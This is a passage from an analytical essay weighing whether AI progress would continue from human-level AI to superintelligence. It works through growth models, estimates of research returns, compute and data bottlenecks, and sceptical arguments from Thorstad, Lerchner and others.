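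Bostrom distinguishes three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to this part of the book, summarises them as a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. The equation alone cannot show which to expect, because Bostrom gave no unit for intelligence and no way to measure recalcitrance.

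### A model with measurable quantities

Economists have a similar model for the growth of technology, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Researchers have adapted it to AI by replacing intelligence with something easier to measure, the efficiency of AI software. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. The model is:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × E^l

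- A is the efficiency of the software.
- E is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- b shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.
- l shows how much a larger workforce helps. It is normally at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- c is a constant.

The returns to research, r, are equal to l ÷ b. This is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

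Now suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(l − b). If l is greater than b, so that r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas if r is below 1, each takes longer.

The table compares two cases. In both, b is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

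| | l = 1.5, so r = 1.5 | l = 0.7, so r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times as long | 1.23 times as long |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | about 16 days | 6.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 40 months | 30 years |
| All doublings together | 41 months | no limit |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between l and b. The example uses an l of 1.5, which is above the normal maximum, only to keep b at 1. With l at 0.9 and b at 0.6, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.81 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take 64 months.

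AI systems that do research would speed up progress a great deal even in the slower case. If b is 1 and research effort never grows, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and ten doublings take more than 1,000 years. With feedback from AI, the same ten doublings take 30 years even if r is only 0.7.

### Why progress would not become infinite

When r is 1.5, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 41 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. The model can be useful even if this would never happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well until some limit flattens the curve. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the model could be accurate for only a short time and still cover a very wide range of ability.

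Physical limits would eventually make progress level off, but Ord describes an obstacle that would matter earlier. The equation treats improvement as continuous, while in practice developers have to build and train a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the "generation time". If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite improvement, so progress cannot become infinite in that period.

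Even a generation time that keeps shrinking may not be enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years, but if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that training runs can currently take three months or more. If every doubling of efficiency required a new three-month training run, the first five doublings in the accelerating case would still take about 34 months, and efficiency would then double every three months. By month 41 it would be about 170 times its starting level instead of infinite.

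That would still be growth of 16-fold a year. Progress could also keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each generation brought a larger gain than the last, such as twofold, then fourfold, then 16-fold. When Ord takes generation time into account, strong feedback normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. ASI requires only a finite improvement, so the impossibility of infinite progress doesn't count against ASI following from AGI.

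### More researchers or better ones?

In the model, AI systems become cheaper to run and therefore more numerous. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because it doesn't require any system to become more intelligent. Like the argument from scale, the model leads to ASI only if a very large AI workforce can do what no individual system can.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model treats more researchers as a perfect substitute for better ones. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper proposes a model that separates the share of research tasks AI can do at all from how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing power. More copies increase the amount of work, but only better systems can take on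 new kinds of task.

Ord argues that leaving out intelligence probably makes the model too conservative. AI researchers could choose to make their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine this with greater efficiency. The effect on r is uncertain, however. Higher intelligence might be worth far more than a larger workforce, which would raise the returns to research. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would give a lower r.

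### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the main published estimates of r, which cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software had become more efficient. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9.

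Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed the work, full automation of AI research would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The estimates are very uncertain, and together their ranges include values above and below 1. Papers are a poor measure of effort because ideas spread between fields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research, but the count for language models excludes that research. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress and had to assume that progress was steady.

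They tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. In continuous yearly rates, its computing grew by about 1.3, its staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of language models by 1.1. They gave computing a weight of 0.67, based on its estimated share of research spending. If staff have the remaining 0.33, the calculation is:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

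This estimate is just below the threshold. It leaves out research done outside OpenAI, which OpenAI could also use. Ho and Whitfill think effort and computing power probably grew more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, including universities would lower the growth in inputs and raise r.

Figures like these can also change when people copy them. In a draft, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini used estimates that Erdil and colleagues had published in 2024. A reader pointed out that the lower end of a 90 percent range should be 0.82, not 0.082, and questioned the figure of 1.51 for linear programming, an optimisation method, because a table in the original paper seemed to show 1.077. Kirk-Giannini accepted the correction to the range and explained that the draft was meant to use a simpler set of estimates, which also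 changed one figure from 1.58 to 1.66. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, still includes values below and above 1.

A more important correction is that computing power, which AI researchers need for their experiments, would not grow in step with their numbers. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input and stays fixed, extra researchers can increase only the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides every estimate of r by about three. The central range of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. If research cannot keep growing without more computing power, however many researchers there are, no value of r is high enough to keep progress accelerating.

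Whether this correction is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and AI might improve those predictions. The uncorrected estimates therefore do not establish that r would be above 1 once AI did all the research. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

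### Feedback through the rest of the economy

AI can improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

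This condition is easier to meet than the one for software alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and its research capacity is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Suppose also that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Research capacity then increases by 1.1 doublings. Because this is more than one, the two fields together can sustain accelerating progress, although neither could alone.

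Davidson and colleagues ran what they describe as a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI. Full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give an infinite result. The simulation therefore shows how quickly growth might accelerate, but not where it would end. Davidson and colleagues also found that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The result does not depend on software having an r above 1, but feedback through chips and factories is slower than feedback through software because chips and factories have to be built.

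*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when companies share improvements, progress can be self-amplifying across the industry even if it would fade within each company alone. This self-amplification can still end later as research gets harder.

### Weak and strong versions

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version is close to the one Thorstad criticises, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The weak version requires only a burst of progress large enough to matter for safety. They argue that the weak version would be nearly as worrying, and that the case for it is much stronger. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement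 could credibly bring important changes in a short time.

The weak version is easier to defend because it doesn't require r to be above 1. In the slower case from the table, r is 0.7. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, progress would become about 25 times as fast (100^0.7), and the first doubling would take two weeks instead of 12 months. Each later doubling would still take 23 percent longer than the last, but the first ten, which together increase efficiency a thousandfold, would take about 14 months instead of 30 years.

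The calculation ignores limits on computing power, which could make the burst much smaller. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which researchers and computing power can only partly replace each other. With one common setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the formula gives researchers and computing power equal weight, 100 times as many researchers would speed it up about sixfold, and the first doubling would take two months.

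In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that software improvements alone have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. These are rough judgements, and a reader pointed out in a comment that half the inputs to one of the main estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

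A burst of this size might not turn an AGI into an ASI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, so three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase. That might be enough for a system that already matches the best experts to outperform all of them. It is less likely to be enough for a system that starts at the level of a typical person and has to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together.

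## The case that progress would slow before superintelligence

The arguments from scale and from self-improvement both depend on progress continuing well beyond AGI. Thorstad makes the fullest case for doubting this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and questions only the growth that others expect afterwards. He gives five reasons: the claim that such growth will happen is extraordinary, good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow progress, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not produced the evidence so strong a claim needs, but he does not argue that one is physically impossible.

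### How much evidence the claim needs

Thorstad argues against the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Under ordinary exponential growth, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, or 20 years with a doubling every two years.

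Rapid growth also tends to end. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that the initial probability assigned to an intelligence explosion should be low, and that a few suggestive considerations are not enough to raise it much.

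The best reply is that ASI could follow from AGI without hyperbolic growth (growth that becomes infinite in finite time), and this weaker claim needs less evidence. A prediction that progress will stop somewhere between the level of a typical person and ASI also needs support. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, and someone who expects AI progress to slow should be able to name a cause too. Thorstad tries to do so with his other four reasons.

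He also argues that Chalmers gives far too little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's only example, Alan Turing's part in designing the computer, comes from a single moment in the history of computing, which was unusually favourable because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, as the next step of Chalmers's argument requires.

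These criticisms defeat the example, but there is now better evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the 15 percent needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

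### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. He gives three examples:

- In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.
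- Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every two years, only because companies put far more money and people into the work.

One cause of the decline is that people need longer and longer to learn what is already known in their field. AI systems doing research would avoid this, but Thorstad argues that the main cause is the problems themselves, not who works on them.

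The chip example is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it sounds. In those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. In the growth model used for AI software, that would be an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. Progress can therefore accelerate even when ideas get much harder to find. Drug research is a much worse case, because a fortyfold increase in spending would have produced only the same number of new drugs.

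Genewein and colleagues answer the chip example by arguing that the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human engineers, which took decades to grow eighteenfold. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the same budget could run eighteen times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from rising investment, and without it the increase would take about two years. A company could also reach that number within hours by moving chips from other work. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the need for more researchers may slow progress only slightly.

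The comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect, because ideas get harder to find as people make discoveries, not as years pass. If AI researchers made 43 years' worth of discoveries in two years, they would also use up 43 years' worth of easy ideas. The eighteen-fold increase in their number would be enough for that stretch of progress, but the next stretch would need another increase.

Genewein and colleagues also say that their argument covers only the thinking in research. Eighteen times as many AI chemists cannot run eighteen times as many reactions in the same laboratory. People who improve chips have to manufacture them, and even researchers who work entirely on computers have to run increasingly large experiments and wait for the results.

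### One slow step can limit the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of the work instantly. The project still takes 10 hours, so it is only ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes at its share of the work. Thorstad argues that rapid self-improvement requires removing every major bottleneck, since one is enough to slow the whole process.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, estimates how severe such limits might be. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending, and the tasks combine in the same way as the hours in the project above. Even infinitely productive machines would then have a limited effect:

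| What becomes infinitely productive | Largest initial increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines already do | 1.44-fold |
| All the tasks that machines already do | 2.25-fold |
| All of those, plus 25 percent of the tasks people do | 4-fold |
| All of those, plus 90 percent of the tasks people do | 225-fold |

The factor of 2.25 comes from two effects. Removing the third of the work that machines do makes research 1.5 times as fast, and putting the money saved into the human tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast again.

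An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which Jones co-wrote, found bottlenecks of about this strength in the median field. Jones also notes that a computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate.

AGI, however, would differ from a faster calculator because it would take over tasks that people do now. The last row of the table shows how much that could matter. Jones expects superintelligence to bring enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but perhaps only modest ones in drug development or particle physics.

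The number of tasks left to humans can also fall, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. However, in the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research has separate returns for making AI cheaper to run and for enabling it to do new kinds of task. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1, so rapid progress in one area cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

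Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" if AI is good at improving only some parts of an AI system. If training consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Progress would look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the other process accounted for almost all of the cost.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

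Although AI research consists largely of programming, it also requires computing power, because researchers test their ideas by training models. Whether a huge AI workforce could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on how far careful thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company increases computing power per researcher when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

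Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used two alternative assumptions: that research needs computing power, or that it needs experiments nearly as large as the biggest models of the time, which require more computing power as those models grow.

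| Data used | σ if research needs computing power | σ if research needs large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

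The two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions because computing power became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the relevant input is computing power, that share grew as the price fell, as one would expect if computing could replace researchers. If the relevant input is large experiments, the share grew as the price rose, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

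If σ is above 1, software alone could produce an explosion as long as r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, it could do so only if ideas became *easier* to find as software improved. That would mean human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Taking the size of the largest models into account lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the more optimistic description, under which the estimate should not have changed. The less optimistic description relies on worse data, though. Whitfill and Wu had a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI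 used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave results qualitatively similar to the main ones. However, the 0.89 in the table is on the other side of the threshold, by about one standard error. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Newer evidence suggests that better thinking can replace some experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at choosing which experiments to run. Better choices yield more progress from the same chips, and the tests suggest that this benefit doubles with every 4.6 ECI points. One set of assumptions in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, had the benefit doubling about every 8 points. Substituting 4.6 raised from 51 to 88 percent the share of simulations in which better research judgement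 alone led to a singularity. This result assumes that the trend continues throughout the forecast, and it also depends on assumptions about aspects of research judgement that the tests do not measure.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several successive rounds of design, building and testing. Some steps in training an AI model must also wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating each other's work.

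He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator or software that coordinates teams of agents. The useful research effort is then the number of researchers or the number this technology can accommodate, whichever is smaller.

A simplified version of his idea fits into the growth model for AI software. Suppose l is 0.9 and b is 0.6, so that r is 1.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The outcome depends on how much the number who can work usefully at once grows in the meantime, if that number is the limit from the start:

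| Growth in useful researchers per doubling of efficiency | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.81 times as long | 4.7 years |
| 1.74-fold | 0.92 times as long | 7.1 years |
| 1.59-fold | equally long | 10 years |
| 1.41-fold | 1.11 times as long | 16.7 years |

Trammell describes outcomes like those in the first three rows: an explosion at full speed, a slower explosion, and steady growth that is faster than before. An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, but that number has never grown as fast as a population of AI researchers could.

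Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Limits on parallel work could delay it, but he does not claim that they must, because hardly anyone has studied how quickly those limits can be raised. The limits also apply only to the number of researchers, so AI researchers could still speed up progress by becoming more intelligent.

### Chips, energy and money

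Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth eventually runs into physical constraints, and Moore's law is his main example. Packing more transistors into a chip makes the chip harder to cool, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Most of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it had already ended.

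So far, AI hardware has not slowed down accordingly. Epoch AI's latest figure for the performance per dollar of AI chips is growth of 1.49 times a year, slightly faster than the 1.41 times a year needed to double every two years. One reason is specialisation. The computer scientist John Hennessy explains in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that chips tailored to a particular kind of work can do more arithmetic each time they fetch data from memory.

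Moving data may be a more serious limit than the size of transistors. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued that people debating superintelligence often neglect the physical reality of computation. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he thinks data movement and the "von Neumann bottleneck" constrain progress. The bottleneck arises because most computers keep data in a memory separate from the processor, so a faster processor may spend more time waiting. If a chip spends half its time moving data and half calculating, doubling the speed of calculation makes the chip only 1.33 times as fast overall. Hennessy adds that doing many operations in parallel can hide the delay in fetching each piece of data, but does not remove the limit on how much data can move per second.

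Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports his view that developers vastly underuse their existing chips, and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude. He notes that leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of what the hardware could do.

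Using the chips fully would therefore multiply computing power by five, as much as four years of chip improvement at the current rate, but this gain is available only once. Some of the capacity is probably unused because data does not arrive in time, which is the problem Dettmers describes. His argument is mainly a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive. If AGI does arrive, hardware will have been good enough for it, and anyone who expects hardware limits to prevent ASI must explain why they would allow AGI but not ASI.

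A shortage of money or energy could also slow software progress, because some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possible reply that researchers may have found these improvements because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the existing scale.

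### Exponential inputs and linear results

Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence lags this far behind computing power, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

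But linear progress is enough to pass any fixed target. Chess programs overtook the world champion in this way and then kept improving. By the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points, almost as much as the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If spending on chips stopped growing and the other trends continued, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, and progress would slow by a third, to about 10 points a year.

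Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. These odds are one, though they hardly measure general intelligence. His objection is strong against claims that intelligence will multiply a thousandfold, since it is unclear what that would mean, but much weaker against the claim that AI will come to outperform people.

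### A fast leap, or superintelligence at any speed?

These objections mostly count against AI going from the human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. They are much weaker against the claim that ASI would eventually follow from AGI. Thorstad himself says that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". If ASI means being slightly better than the best individual in most fields, reaching it might require only research of that kind. The DeepMind standard, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts, is much more demanding. But even if intelligence doubled only every two years, which Thorstad counts as too slow for an intelligence explosion, it would rise a thousandfold in two decades.

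Ruling out ASI altogether requires an upper limit on progress, not just a slowdown. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes such a limit, in which each improvement is half as large as the one before, so a system's intelligence never more than doubles. This assumption is much stronger than the claim that ideas get harder to find. In the growth model with an r of 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency has no upper limit. The paper supports its assumption by pointing out that AI systems tend to improve quickly at first and then run into difficulties. However, AI progress since 2016 does not fit gains that halve with every generation.

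In some fields, slow experiments could also keep AI below the speed that the DeepMind standard requires, and a permanent weakness in some domains would count against a system under any definition of ASI. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but remain slow in messier subjects. The resulting system would be extraordinary at mathematics but would not be an ASI unless it discovered a way of learning that also worked where answers are hard to check.

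## The case that machines trained on human work cannot go beyond it

The obstacles discussed so far are mostly shortages of computing power, useful experiments or easy discoveries. Other sceptics doubt that training on text, images and code made by people, which is largely how today's systems learn, can lead far beyond what people already know. The mildest version of this view is that current methods will run out of material or fail to teach essential skills. A stronger version is that AI trained on human work can rearrange human concepts but cannot form basic new ones. The most radical sceptics argue that machines cannot reach even the human level, which would rule out AGI itself.

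### When the human text runs out

People write new text much more slowly than developers enlarge their models. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

Models can write more training text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse, partly because rare content disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none contains the fact, in which case later generations cannot learn it. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own output makes its performance plateau or even decline.

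Keeping the original human text in the mix prevents much of this damage. To improve a model, however, the new data has to be better than what the model would normally write. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, shows one way to produce such data. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search then examines where they lead and often finds a better one. The network is trained to choose that better move without searching, which improves the next search. AlphaZero became superhuman this way, starting from the rules and no human games. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve similarly, with one model using extra computation to find good answers and the next trained to give those answers directly.

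The method needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker or a test suite can check answers in mathematics or programming. No comparable test exists for a business strategy or an interpretation of the French Revolution. Self-generated data could therefore sustain progress in some subjects long after human text runs out, while progress in others continued to depend on human judgement or slow real-world results.

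Developers have already begun to change where they get their training signal. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. They conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. OpenAI's pretraining results have also been improving faster recently, which suggests the shortage is not yet severe.

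Current systems also have trouble with continual learning and robust planning. These weaknesses are mainly reasons to doubt that AGI is near, because an AI that could not learn a new job or carry a plan through would struggle to match a typical person at most kinds of work. Developers who had built an AGI would presumably have largely solved both problems, so neither is a convincing reason to expect progress to stop between AGI and ASI.

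### The abstraction barrier

Lerchner's hypothesis, the abstraction barrier, could explain why progress would stop there. A system might learn everything a typical person can do from human work, and still be unable to add anything fundamental to it. As Genewein and colleagues present it, the argument has four premises:

- Science advances partly through basic new concepts, such as force or the electromagnetic field.
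- People formed these concepts by interacting with the physical world and testing their ideas against it.
- AI systems trained mainly on human products receive the concepts ready-made, as symbols, and learn to recombine them.
- Recombining existing concepts cannot produce a basic new one.

If ASI requires basic new concepts, no individual system trained on human work could become an ASI, though a collective might still qualify through speed and numbers. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, a basic new concept does more than summarise known patterns, because it makes thoughts possible that were not available before.

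Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but nobody alive in 1600 could have done it either. People needed three centuries, thousands of researchers and many new instruments. A fair comparison would give the AI similar resources, including the ability to run experiments and build on the results. In the thought experiment, the AI's failure to reach relativity quickly would reflect the limits of text from 1600 as much as the limits of the AI.

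In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that a physical process counts as symbolic computation only because someone with experiences, whom he calls a mapmaker, has divided continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation cannot produce consciousness.

Even if a computer's states have meaning only because people assigned it, that does not by itself limit what the computer can discover. People can assign the meaning once, for example by deciding how a camera turns light into numbers, and a program can then find patterns in those numbers that no person has noticed. Its predictions can be correct whether or not it experiences anything.

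Chess provides evidence that machines can form concepts people lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes work by Schut and colleagues, who looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that were new to human players. They then taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, so people could use them too.

This is strong evidence against the view that computation cannot discover new concepts. It is much weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because AlphaZero did not learn from human games. It also had the exact rules of the game and could play millions of games in a simulator, whereas no simulator contains undiscovered physics. Genewein and colleagues accept that learning through interaction may be the way past the barrier. They add that AI would then have to test its new concepts in the physical world, at the speed of real experiments.

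### Combining, exploring and transforming ideas

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, such as a new theorem in an established theory. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and discovered curved geometries.

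In these terms, the abstraction barrier would limit AI to the first two kinds. But the step from exploring rules to changing them can be small. A program could delete each of Euclid's five postulates in turn in less than a second. The hard part was seeing that the geometry without the parallel postulate was consistent and worth studying, which took mathematicians about two thousand years.

Boden herself did not think transformation was beyond computers. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), she expected AI to find it harder to judge new ideas than to produce them. If she was right, the main obstacle is judging ideas, which also limits self-generated data. AI could then change the rules of its subject most successfully where a proof or an experiment quickly shows whether the change was worthwhile.

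### Could an AI have discovered general relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a practical test at a summit in New Delhi. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether an AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

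Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, predicted that language models would fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction (finding a general rule in many examples), deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He argues that Einstein needed abduction because the other two could not have produced the theory.

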